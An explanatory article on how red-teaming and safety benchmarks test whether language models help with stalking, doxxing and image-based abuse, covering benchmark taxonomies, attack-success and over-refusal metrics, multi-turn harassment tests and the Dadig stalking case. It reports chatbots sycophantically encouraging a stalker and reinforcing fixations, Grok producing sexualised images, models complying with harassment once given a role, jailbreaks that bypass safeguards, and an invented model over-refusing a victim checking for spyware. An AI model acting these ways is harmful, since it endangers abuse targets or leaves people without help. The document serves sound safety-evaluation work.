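# Designing red-teaming and safety benchmarks for stalking, doxxing and image-based abuse facilitated by language models

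## Stalking, doxxing and image-based abuse, and how a safety test for them works

Technology-facilitated abuse means using digital tools to control, monitor, harass or humiliate someone, often a partner or former partner. It includes stalking, doxxing and image-based abuse, and abusers can now get help with all three from large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers and outside researchers test how readily models provide this help. They disagree about how to build these safety tests, partly because these harms differ from the hazards that developers test for more often, such as weapons advice.

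### The three harms

Stalking is repeated unwanted pursuit, contact or monitoring that causes fear or distress. A single message or visit does not usually qualify. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million people aged 16 or over in the United States, about 1.3% of that age group, were stalked in 2019. The rate for women was more than twice the rate for men, and only 29% of victims went to the police. The survey predates today's chatbots, so it does not measure the effect of language models on stalking.

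Doxxing is finding or publishing a person's identity, address or other private details without consent, in a way that exposes them to harm. *Doxing*, by Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, divides it into revealing who is behind an anonymous account, publishing details that let others contact or locate a person, and releasing sensitive material, such as medical records, to damage a reputation. The information is usually accurate, which sets doxxing apart from defamation, and much of it may come from public sources. eSafety's definition also requires intent to cause harm. This suits a regulator reviewing a post after the event, but it is hard to apply when testing a chatbot, because the tester can see what the model disclosed but can judge the motive only from the wording of the request. A model that finds a hidden address for one user has also already done something dangerous, even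 if nobody posts the address.

Image-based abuse is making, altering, sharing or threatening to share images of a person, usually sexual ones, without their consent. It includes deepfakes, which are synthetic pictures or recordings that appear to show a real person. Cerise, Lentz and colleagues (2025) point out in *How AI Is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, a paper for UN Women, that once such an image circulates, an unknown number of copies may remain on private devices where nobody can find or remove them. They add that some deepfake laws define an intimate image by white, Western standards and so do not protect women for whom a different kind of picture would be a violation. Test writers also have to decide what counts as intimate.

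Stalking, doxxing and image-based abuse each have a particular target, the person a request to the model would harm, who is usually not in the conversation. A test can judge instructions for making a nerve agent largely by their content, because they are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. But the same answer giving a home address is useful to a courier and dangerous in the hands of a man whose former wife has moved to get away from him.

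The abuser also tends to know the target. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, 67% of stalking victims knew their stalker, and among people stalked both in person and through technology, 35% named an intimate partner. Such an abuser may already know the target's friends, habits and workplace, and needs no rare expertise. They may lack only a single fact, a plan or encouragement.

A stalker's requests can also be ordinary ones, such as asking when a gym opens or how to word an apology. Each gives a model little reason for alarm, and the harm may lie only in the sequence. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, makes this point about Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's standing instructions tell it to assume good intent and to refuse only where the intent to do something prohibited is clear. The researchers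 consider this rule a poor fit for stalking, because a question about somebody's routine or workplace can be deliberately ambiguous.

McGlynn and colleagues also reviewed what xAI had published about its safety tests. The company reported refusal rates for requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. They found no sign that it had tested whether its models would help with stalking or doxxing. They relied on the public record up to March 2026, so they cannot rule out private tests, but outsiders have no score to examine.

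### What a language model can contribute

Abusers had search engines, spyware and photo editors long before chatbots. A useful test therefore measures uplift, which is how much more an abuser can do with the model than with the tools they already have. Uplift varies a good deal with the task.

The most obvious way a language model can contribute to this abuse is by finding information. Cerise and colleagues describe how AI can link scattered data into a profile of someone who has tried to stay anonymous, which they consider most dangerous for women hiding from a stalker or former partner. A model without internet access can do little of this when the target is a private individual. An agent, a model that acts over several steps with tools such as web search, can collect the data itself.

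A model can also help a user plan abuse. McGlynn and colleagues concede that search engines already turn up much of the same material, but a chatbot delivers it quickly, tailors it to the user's circumstances and answers follow-up questions. They call this role "chatbot-enabled" abuse, one of four they distinguish. Their study draws on published cases, a document review and 15 interviews with specialists, so it can show that such help occurs, but it does not measure how much more abuse results.

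Harassment takes a lot of writing, which a language model can produce quickly. A model can write many versions of an unwanted message, or change its tone until the target answers. According to Cerise and colleagues, some abusers have used AI to compose threats from the victim's own words and personal data, though they don't say how many.

Affirming a grievance is harder to recognise as help, since the model may supply no facts and no plan. Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, which can make a model sycophantic, meaning it agrees with the user when it should disagree. When a user is fixated on someone who has rejected them, the agreement itself may be dangerous. McGlynn and colleagues cite reporting by the news site Futurism, which identified at least ten cases in which chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, reinforced a user's fixation on another real person. Reporters collected these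 cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common the pattern is among users in general.

Many chatbots can pass a request to an image tool, a separate model that makes or edits pictures. The picture can be abusive even when the chatbot's text is harmless or absent, so a test that checks only the text will miss the abuse. In January 2026, for example, users of the social network X had Grok produce sexualised images of women.

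### The Dadig case

One American prosecution shows how these contributions can mix with conduct that needs no chatbot. In December 2025 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster, on 14 counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, in *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), accused him of a "relentless course of conduct" that made his victims fear for their safety and suffer substantial distress, allegations that match the elements of stalking in the definition above.

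Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats on 19 March 2026. The same office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) describes how he targeted 11 women in several states. He turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, followed them, posted pictures of them without their consent and revealed their names and locations online. Two of the women had protection orders, which he violated. His conduct combined stalking, doxxing and a non-sexual form of image-based abuse, so a test that assigns each request to a single category would have to split the case up. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and called his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

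Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Dadig relied on a chatbot's advice while he stalked his victims, but the offences he admitted do not depend on that, and his plea does not establish what the chatbot told him. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports that Dadig had said on his podcast that he used ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend". According to prosecutors, ChatGPT encouraged him to continue the podcast because the "haters" it attracted meant money, suggested that he might meet his future wife at a gym, and told him to keep messaging women. Much of this is Dadig's own version of his conversations, relayed by prosecutors, and he had reasons to embellish it. FindLaw noted that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was not a defendant and was not accused of wrongdoing.

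If the account is accurate, the replies it describes contain no address, tracking method or threat. Advice to look for a partner at a gym is ordinary unless the person receiving it is following women out of gyms. A test that asked the model outright for stalking instructions could therefore have recorded a perfect refusal and missed this behaviour. The account does not show whether Dadig would have acted differently without the encouragement, since Court Watch also reports that gyms in Pittsburgh had been banning him for harassment since the summer of 2024.

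### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring method, so that models can be compared. Building one starts with a taxonomy, which is a list that names and defines the harms to test for. If the list has an entry for "privacy" but none for stalking, the benchmark may include cases about leaked credit card numbers but none about finding a former partner's new home.

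A test case may be one written request or a long conversation, and it may include a picture or a simulated web search. Together, the cases should have good coverage, meaning that they represent a large share of the relevant kinds of abuse, people and situations. Fifty rewordings of one request about spyware would have poor coverage.

Testers then run the cases on either the bare model, through an API, or the finished product, with its system prompt, filters, memory and search. The choice can change the result, because a filter may block an image that the model would have generated, and a search tool may find an address that the model could not have supplied on its own.

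A person or another model grades each response as harmful or not, and either one needs a written rule. The rule has to cover cases such as a chatbot that declines to find an address but explains which records would contain it. Two graders who judge that case differently will give the same model different scores. The score is a sum of these verdicts, so it depends on every earlier decision, including those about the category list.

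Red teaming is an open-ended attempt by people or programs to make a system behave harmfully, and the testers change their approach as they learn. A red team might notice that a chatbot becomes more accommodating as a user's anger grows, a fault that no existing test case covers. But teams with different skills and amounts of time will find different faults, so the number of faults found is a bad way to rank models. A developer can turn a red team's discovery into a fixed test case and check later models for the same fault, though the test case may miss similar ones.

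### Attack success, refusal and over-refusal

Most benchmarks of this kind report some version of three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the grader finds that the model produced the harmful behaviour. An "attack", a term from computer security, can be a plain, polite request. The refusal rate is the share of all requests that the model declines. The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the model declines because they resemble harmful ones. The table gives ten invented responses from an invented model.

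| Type of request | Label | What the model did | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find where a former partner has moved | Harmful | Refused | Safe |
| Monitor a partner's phone in secret | Harmful | Refused | Safe |
| Make a sexual image of a colleague | Harmful | Refused | Safe |
| Write again to someone who has asked for no contact | Harmful | Wrote the messages | Harmful |
| Identify the owner of an anonymous account | Harmful | Named a person | Harmful |
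| Approve a plan to shame a woman who said no | Harmful | Argued against the plan | Safe |
| Check one's own phone for tracking software | Legitimate | Refused | Over-refusal |
| Apply for a protection order | Legitimate | Answered | Helpful |
| Ask a website to remove an intimate image of oneself | Legitimate | Answered | Helpful |
| Find the office address of a law firm | Legitimate | Answered | Helpful |

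Six of the ten requests are harmful. The model complied with two of them, an attack success rate of 33%, and refused three, a refusal rate of 50%. The two rates do not add up to 100% because the model neither complied nor refused when it argued against the plan to shame someone, which may well have been its best response of the ten. It also refused one of the four legitimate requests, an over-refusal rate of 25%.

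The choice of denominator matters because the 40% refusal rate over all ten requests combines three sensible refusals with one that left a frightened person without help. A model that refused everything would score 0% for attack success and 100% for over-refusal, so the attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate. With only six harmful cases, one changed verdict moves the attack success rate by 17 percentage points. The rate also gives equal weight to an unwanted message and an exposed identity.

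The labels in the second column are also assumptions. Someone who wants to unmask an anonymous account may be a stalker or a person the account has been threatening for months.

People who build or criticise these tests have proposed four ways to improve them. Some would include these harms in a single general list of hazards, alongside weapons and hate speech, so that every model faces the same test. Others want tests to follow the way abuse unfolds, through many small requests and often several tools, because a single request may look innocent. Some scholars and campaigners think survivors, the people who have been or are being abused, should write the categories with specialists in violence against women, because they know forms of abuse that engineers overlook. Others would audit products as people use them, with search, image tools and default settings in place, because that is what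 an abuser would use.

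## The view that one general list of hazards should cover these harms

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the main current example of a general list, the 12 hazard categories in a benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons.

Supporters want a single list partly because scores from separate tests are hard to compare. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers on automated red teaming. They also showed that changing the length of answer the tester allows could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under the scoring methods then in use. If one company reported that its model helped with 5% of stalking requests and another reported 10%, the gap might come entirely from a difference in such a setting.

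A shared list also takes the choice of topics away from the developer. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They complain that developers who do report results pick a narrow and idiosyncratic set of tests. xAI's published tests, which apparently leave out stalking and doxxing, are an example. xAI could decline to run a separate stalking benchmark, but a stalking category in a list that buyers and regulators already read would be harder to avoid. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, its family of benchmarks has covered 109 models, and people from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have worked in the group that develops it.

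The other argument is that categories have more authority when they come from a law or the developer's own rules. The tester can ask why the model breaks those rules, without having to defend a category they invented. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its categories from these sources and tests whether models comply with their developers' own policies. Four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were given the same prompts, and the average refusal rate across the categories in OpenAI's policy fell from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest. Outsiders would have had trouble seeing that change without a fixed set of prompts.

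AI companies' rules already prohibit much of this abuse. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), the study that supplied AIR-Bench's categories, compared 13 sets of policies from nine developers and found that all of them prohibit harassment and privacy violations. Testers would only need to measure whether the models follow these rules, without first persuading those companies that the harms matter.

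### How researchers draw up the lists

AIR 2024 compiles every risk named in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 company policies. The researchers read the policies line by line and merged different wordings of the same risk. They arranged the results in four levels, with four broad areas divided into 16 groups, 45 categories and 314 specific risks. They did this by hand because a language model might have invented entries.

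Zeng and colleagues had language models draft five to ten basic prompts for each of the 314 risks, and people edited them. The team then added variants, some in an uncommon dialect and others that appealed to an authority, which brought the total to 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per risk. The grader, another language model, received separate instructions for each risk. Its agreement with human graders reached a kappa of 0.86, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An earlier benchmark that used a single set of instructions for every category had reached 0.69. Separate instructions are an advantage of a detailed list, since a grader needs different ones to recognise a doxxing response and a bomb recipe.

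MLCommons relied more on discussion. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe how a small group worked on the first list for ten weeks while a larger group commented at weekly meetings. The small group reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than 50 sets of test data, and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. A harm qualified if countries widely recognise it as a crime, or if it poses a heightened risk to society or to individuals. One of their examples of a risk to individuals was a model that gives out sensitive, non-public information about a private person. Privacy was therefore one of the 13 categories on the list, but the first version had tests for only seven categories, which did not include privacy.

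AILuminate, the successor, has tests for all 12 of its categories. Three outside suppliers wrote the prompts, half in the voice of a user who asks outright and half in the voice of one who knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse. Ghosh and colleagues write that MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass it.

Other lists draw more on existing sources. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide for writing 510 harmful behaviours. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) takes three of its 11 categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The other eight come from a review of earlier lists, including HarmBench's.

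If company lawyers leave a harm out of their policies, a benchmark based on those policies may omit it too, and so may later benchmarks based on the first. Non-consensual nudity was nearly omitted this way. Of the company policies examined in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, only that of Stability AI, which makes image generators, covered it. Zeng and colleagues included it because they kept every risk that appeared in any document. They then checked three other leading lists, including HarmBench, and found no category for it in any of them.

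Even a method this thorough can only find risks that an institution has written down. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) credits AIR 2024 with being clear about whose values define harm, but criticises it for not specifying which risks might emerge outside institutional frameworks. The documents also go out of date. President Trump revoked the American one, an executive order of October 2023, in January 2025. AIR 2024 divides harassment into 11 specific risks, including doxxing, threats, trolling and cursing, but stalking is not among them.

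### Which lists are still in use

Most of these lists date from 2024 and, except for AILuminate, now matter mainly as history. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey, still uses AILuminate to summarise how safe leading models are. MLCommons presents version 1.0 as its safety benchmark, alongside a draft benchmark, v0.5, for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. AI Alliance, an industry group, quotes MLCommons as calling the suite v1.1, so it is worth checking which version a published result used.

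HarmBench is still in use, partly as a source of prompts. Waibl and colleagues took some of the prompts for their benchmark, BELLS-O, from it and from similar collections. BELLS-O is the newest of the group, and it tests the filters that companies place around a chatbot rather than the chatbot itself.

### Three requests, five lists

To show how well the lists fit these harms, the table gives the closest category in each list for three requests: tracking a former partner, finding a stranger's home address, and making a sexualised version of a colleague's photo. The placements for HarmBench and BELLS-O are based on the category names.

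| List | Track a former partner | Find a stranger's address | Sexualise a colleague's photo | Published number of test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.5, Vidgen and colleagues | No clear place | Privacy, which has no tests | Sex-related crimes, under intimate-image abuse | 2,050 for all sex-related crimes |
| HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues | No clear place; harassment and bullying is closest | No clear place; there is no privacy category | No clear place; harassment and bullying is closest | 510 in total |
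| AIR-Bench 2024, Zeng and colleagues | Privacy, under location data | Harassment, under doxxing, and also privacy | Non-consensual nudity | 5,694 in total, about 18 per specific risk |
| AILuminate v1.0, Ghosh and colleagues | No clear place; nonviolent crimes is closest | Privacy, unless the address is public | Sex-related crimes, which mentions sharing images but not making them | 1,000 per category in each of two sets |
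| BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues | Privacy or illegal activities | Privacy | Sexual content or privacy | 100 requests per category |

A sixth list, SALAD-Bench, merges eight older sets of questions. Zeng and colleagues found that it covered 32 of AIR 2024's 45 categories, the most of any list they compared, while HarmBench covered 12. But it too had no category for non-consensual nudity, and so none for the colleague's photo.

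Tracking a former partner fits AILuminate's hazard categories worst overall. None of the definitions mentions stalking. The definition of nonviolent crimes lists threats, intimidation, psychological abuse and hacking only as examples, so stalking could reasonably count. The privacy definition is a poor fit because it prohibits responses that contain someone's private details, and advice on how to follow a person's movements may contain none.

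The gap matters less when graders judge an answer than when suppliers write the prompts. Ghosh and colleagues tell graders to mark a response as a violation if it breaks the rule for any category, whichever category the prompt came from. Under their guidance, generic information that anyone could find is usually acceptable, but a model must not enable a crime by combining available information into a plan of action. A surveillance plan assembled from harmless facts should therefore fail. But graders can apply that rule only if some supplier wrote a prompt that invites such a plan, and the definitions don't include an instruction to write one. Outsiders cannot easily check whether anyone did, since the official prompts are secret and MLCommons openly publishes only a tenth of the practice set.

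The stranger's address seems easier because AILuminate gives a home address as an example of information that a model should not reveal, and AIR-Bench has a specific entry for doxxing. But AILuminate makes an exception for publicly available information, and much doxxing uses public sources. A grader could therefore accept the disclosure of an address because it appears in a property register, even though the person looking for it could not have found it alone. The exception makes sense for a politician's voting record, but it could also excuse revealing the address of someone in hiding, which would put them in danger.

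AIR-Bench clearly covers a request to make a sexual picture of a colleague, but AILuminate covers it less clearly. The 2024 version from MLCommons listed "intimate-image based abuse", which is broad enough to include making an image. AILuminate instead refers to the non-consensual sharing of sexually intimate content, with revenge porn as the example, and a user who keeps the picture hasn't shared it. A grader might still count the request as sexual harassment, which can be visual under the same definition, but another grader could disagree.

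BELLS-O's "sexual content" category classifies a request by what the photo shows, but the harm comes from the colleague's lack of consent. A filter could do well in that category by blocking anything explicit and still miss a request that never uses a sexual word.

These benchmarks also score only text responses. HarmBench includes 110 behaviours that come with a picture, but the model responds in words. AILuminate's safety test is text-only, and MLCommons lists attacks on image generators as in development. A good score on any of these benchmarks would show, at most, that a model declined to discuss making an abusive image.

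The number of prompts per harm depends heavily on how the list is built. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* splits privacy into 72 specific risks by pairing each kind of violation with each kind of data, such as health records or location. At about 18 prompts per risk, privacy would get roughly 1,300 prompts, while all 11 kinds of harassment would share about 200 and doxxing would have about 18. The 72-to-1 ratio between privacy and doxxing results from how the researchers combined terms in the policies, not from a decision that privacy deserves that much more attention.

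### What the published results reveal

The published scores mostly describe models as a whole. Of the 22 models that Zeng and colleagues tested in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of the prompts and Databricks's DBRX Instruct only 15%. They also judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against each company's own usage policy. The Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of prompts in most of the categories Anthropic prohibits, but did worse on several, including adult content and erotica. OpenAI's models refused less often. All of these models are long out of date, so the figures are useful for showing how the method works, not for judging current products.

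AILuminate reports grades instead of percentages. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets "Very Good", while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro get "Good". Most of the grades are relative to a reference system. "Good" means that the model gave between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as that system, and "Very Good" means fewer than half as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, requiring that fewer than 0.1% of responses violate the rules. Readers therefore can't tell from GPT-4o's grade how often it would help someone find an address.

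More recent models have similar grades. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" in ordinary use, and that every model tested became less safe when users tried to get around its safeguards. These results are weak evidence of how well or badly a model handles stalking, doxxing and image-based abuse, because it could earn such a grade either by handling these requests well or by handling other categories well enough to make up for doing badly on these.

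### Whether averages hide these harms

Critics of general lists object that they split tracking, doxxing and image-based abuse among three or four categories, where the results are averaged with those for unrelated crimes. In a case like Brett Dadig's, a model might do slightly badly in each category, and no single score would show that it was useful to a stalker.

A filter can detect most harmful requests overall and still miss more than half of those in one category. Waibl and colleagues report that the best filters detect 93% to 96% of harmful content. Their set of requests contains 1,100 harmful ones, 100 from each category. A filter that caught 95% of these would miss 55, and all 55 could be privacy requests. Its overall score would be the same if it missed five requests in each category.

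The early results from MLCommons contain a milder, real example. Vidgen and colleagues measured how often their reference models gave unsafe responses, using the worst of three candidate models for each category. The rate was 1.2% overall but 3.0% for sex-related crimes, the highest of the seven categories. Hate speech made up 63% of the prompts and sex-related crimes less than 5%, so the overall rate mostly reflected hate speech. Even the 3.0% rate combined intimate-image abuse with trafficking, sexual assault, prostitution and indecent exposure.

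Supporters of general lists reply that this is a fault in reporting, which anyone can fix without building a new benchmark. The best evidence for them comes from Zeng and colleagues, who used a general list and reported results for each specific risk. Models refused hate speech more reliably than any other category, and nearly all of them rejected prompts that attacked people for their age, but many complied when the target was gender or occupation. Within self-harm, they were less likely to refuse prompts about cutting than prompts about suicide. Reporting only category averages would have hidden both weaknesses. The team also published its prompts, responses and grades, so readers interested only in doxxing can look at those results.

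MLCommons has partly accepted the point. In the 2024 version of its benchmark, a model's overall grade was its lowest grade in any category, so a good result on weapons could not offset a failure on sex-related crimes. AILuminate gives an overall grade and a separate grade for each of its 12 hazards. Neither measure goes far enough for these harms, because the categories are so broad. A grade for sex-related crimes does not isolate image-based abuse, and no AILuminate grade isolates stalking.

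The reply therefore works better for some of these harms than for others. Doxxing and non-consensual nudity have entries in AIR-Bench, so testers can report them separately, although a percentage based on about 18 prompts is unreliable. Stalking has no entry of its own in any of the five lists in the table, so finer reporting can't produce a separate result for it unless a benchmark includes stalking prompts and labels them as such.

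Vidgen and colleagues mention letting each prompt carry several labels, which would help. They had required every prompt to fit exactly one category, and admitted that this made some prompts less realistic and left out important combinations. With several labels, a request to find a former partner's new address could count under both privacy and stalking. Testers could then report one score for technology-facilitated abuse across the whole list, which would mostly answer the critics' complaint about scattering. This would take little work compared with building a new benchmark, and it would keep the comparability that makes general lists attractive.

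However, more labels would not change the kind of prompt the lists contain, and on this point the objection is harder to answer. Zeng and colleagues wanted prompts whose risky intention was clear to a human reader. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. Vidgen and colleagues excluded prompts whose danger depends on context, such as a question about what games 15-year-old boys like, which might come from a parent or a predator. All three teams had a good reason for these rules, since graders agree more readily about clear cases, but such rules would also exclude a stalker's question about a gym's opening hours.

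## The view that tests should follow the way abuse unfolds

A stalker's question about a gym's opening hours is more worrying if a woman who trains there has blocked him, so supporters of dedicated tests want test cases to include this kind of history. They would examine how a model behaves over a whole course of conduct and choose situations systematically, so that the tests cover common forms of abuse.

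Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, already treats this abuse as a pattern. Its *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* defines coercive control as abusive behaviour that continues over time, creates fear and denies someone independence within a relationship.

### Why single requests miss the pattern

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him word an apology to his former partner. Two messages later he mentions that she has blocked him, then asks for another way to reach her. The last request would be harmless from someone who had lost her phone number. A benchmark that contained only that request could not test whether the model takes the block into account.

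Abuse also changes with the target's response. If she stops replying, the abuser may start writing to her friends, and if she moves, he may start looking for her address. Each step tends to be more serious than the last, and a model that has helped with the earlier ones may keep helping.

Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, apply this argument to agents that can remember and schedule things. Noting what upsets someone, drafting a follow-up and arranging when to send it can each look like ordinary help, and the manipulation may only become visible later. Their benchmark has 110 single prompts, some from the side of people who want to manipulate someone and the rest from the side of people being targeted. The prompts rise through five levels, from direct emotional pressure to plans with several steps, and a set of staged conversations provides a further stress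 test. An average of 11 prompts for each level and side is too few to show precisely where a model starts to fail. The benchmark also covers romance fraud, so only part of it concerns stalking.

There is some evidence that commercial products have this weakness. *Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) summarises an experiment that tested such products with four coercive control scenarios. The research team found that users could manipulate the products over several turns, and that repeated use could make the harm worse.

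### The Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark

In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark out of whole conversations. They used real harassing posts from two existing collections, one from Twitter and one from Instagram, as seeds for invented conversations.

Three language models worked in sequence. The first reduced a post to at most three keywords. The second turned the keywords into a scenario with a platform, a harasser, a target and a goal for the harasser, and fitted it to one of eight types of harassment. The third was instructed to write a conversation of 5 to 20 turns between the two people. The researchers varied the process, for example by giving both people personalities, and produced seven sets totaling 14,284 conversations.

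The eight types are:

- insults
- flaming, a short and heated exchange of rude or vulgar messages
- threats or blackmail
- curses, or exclusion from a group
- sexual harassment
- attacks on someone's race, culture or sexuality
- attacks on someone's intelligence
- flooding, which means drowning someone out with repeated or meaningless messages

Another language model rated the conversations and gave them nearly the highest possible scores for plausibility. Three people checked a sample of 480. Their ratings matched the model's 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the person, and the model generally rated the harassment as less severe than they did.

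In the test, one agent plays the harasser and another the target, for up to ten turns. The opening message comes from the invented conversations, and the agents then respond to each other. In the simplest condition, the researchers only assigned the two roles and gave the harasser a goal. They ran the test on Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

A language model then graded each turn separately, marking any of the eight types and noting refusals. The metrics count only the first five turns. The attack success rate is the share of conversations in which at least one of those turns contains harassment. The refusal rate is a share of turns, so the two rates have different denominators. "Turns to success" is the average position of the first harassing turn among conversations that have one.

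| Result with plain role assignment | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 39.4% | 63.8% |
| Refusal rate | 24.7% | 10.6% |
| Turns to success | 3.66 | 1.39 |
| Conversations with insults | 26.6% | 50.6% |
| With flaming | 15.7% | 38.8% |
| With curses or exclusion | 20.0% | 7.3% |
| With threats or blackmail | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| With attacks on intelligence | 11.8% | 14.6% |
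| With attacks on race, culture or sexuality | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| With sexual harassment | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| With flooding | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Deliberate attacks on the models' safeguards generally raised the success rates, in some cases to nearly 100%.

The figures for turns to success support longer tests for both models, but much more strongly for Gemini. Gemini's harassing conversations took an average of 3.66 turns to turn harassing, with five turns counted, so at most about a third can have done so on the first turn, and a single-message test would have missed the rest. Llama's average was 1.39, which means that such a test would have found at least six in ten of its harassing conversations.

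Newer models have long since replaced both of these, so the rates don't show how current products behave. The benchmark also suits insults better than stalking. A grader can recognise an insult from one message without knowing anything about the two people. Stalking takes place over weeks, in real places, and often consists of messages that would be friendly if the target wanted them, so it is much harder to simulate in ten turns. None of the eight types is stalking or doxxing.

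The grading may partly explain why almost no flooding was found. Flooding usually consists of repetition, which a grader that reads one turn at a time is unlikely to detect. It would miss a stalker's tenth polite message for the same reason. A grader would have to read the whole conversation to catch either, which adds to existing doubts about how reliable model graders are.

The benchmark also has the model play the harasser and send the abuse itself, whereas in most cases that worry specialists, a person asks the model for help and then decides what to do with it. A model that refuses to insult anyone might still help a user plan to turn up at someone's workplace.

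### How to write a conversation as a test case

Testers can write the user's side of a conversation in advance, have a model improvise it, or hire people to play the part.

A fixed script gives every model the same messages, so results are easy to compare. But if the model asks whether the woman wants to hear from the user, the next scripted message may ignore the question, and the conversation stops making sense. A simulated user can answer, as in the benchmark from Padhi and colleagues, but then each model faces a slightly different conversation, and a difference in their results may come from the simulated user. Human testers are the most convincing but by far the slowest. It therefore seems sensible to use scripts for published comparisons, and simulated users or human testers to look for new failures.

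Testers should also give the model the final request on its own, because the full conversation can't show by itself whether the model took the history into account. Suppose a man asks for another way to reach his former partner. A good model might help if that is his only message, but decline if he has already mentioned being blocked. A model that helps in both cases has probably ignored the history. One that refuses in both has reacted only to the request, and will also refuse someone who has just lost a phone number.

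The score should also record when the model first helped and what help it gave. If a model supplies a plan on the third turn and objects on the fifth, grading only the last response would count the conversation as a pass, even though the user already has the plan.

### Steering red teamers towards untested areas

When red teamers choose their own attacks, they tend to repeat the ones they know or find easy, so adding red teamers may only produce more of the same attacks. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this at Google DeepMind by giving red teamers a different set of instructions for each conversation.

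Each red teamer works from a template with up to five parameters. Software picks a rule for them to make the chatbot break, how aggressively to try, and a type of use to imitate, such as looking up information. The red teamer chooses a topic. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the software also names a demographic group to target. Because the software combines values at random, the attempts spread over combinations that few people would think to try. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed model, averaging 16.4 turns each.

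The instructions clearly affected what people tested. Weidinger and colleagues sorted a sample of the conversations by subject, along with samples from two earlier efforts that gave red teamers more freedom, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Bias about gender and race, mostly concerning women, was the subject of 25% of the STAR sample, compared with 4% of Anthropic's and 1% of DEF CON's. The STAR team had asked red teamers to test that subject. However, only 7 of STAR's 3,976 sampled conversations were in the group about personal and financial data, the nearest one to doxxing, compared with 494 from DEF CON. Red teamers who are given parameters test what the designers thought to include, so the method cannot help with doxxing until the designers notice that it is missing.

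A team testing for stalking could use tactics and relationships as parameters in place of demographic groups. It could track how many conversations cover each combination and assign the least-covered ones next. The list of parameters would have to be short, since red teamers must keep them all in mind while they talk to the chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues used no more than five for that reason, and they warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such tight instructions.

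Random combinations also let researchers look for failures that appear only when two features are combined. In STAR, adding up the separate effects of race and gender did not predict the model's tendency to produce hate speech or stereotypes about groups defined by both. For stalking, the equivalent would be a model that handles questions about monitoring and questions about spouses well, but mishandles requests to monitor a spouse.

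### A grid of 320 situations

A study from Barcelona found almost exactly that. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six AI systems for short first-person messages that justified digital abuse. They varied four features:

- the abuse, which was image-based abuse, monitoring, sexual harassment or threats
- the relationship, with five values from spouse to stranger
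- whether the target had ever consented, with four values
- how strongly the target resisted, with four values from visible discomfort to blocking, reporting or seeking legal advice

Multiplying these gives 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 320 situations. With five wordings of each, every system received 1,600 requests.

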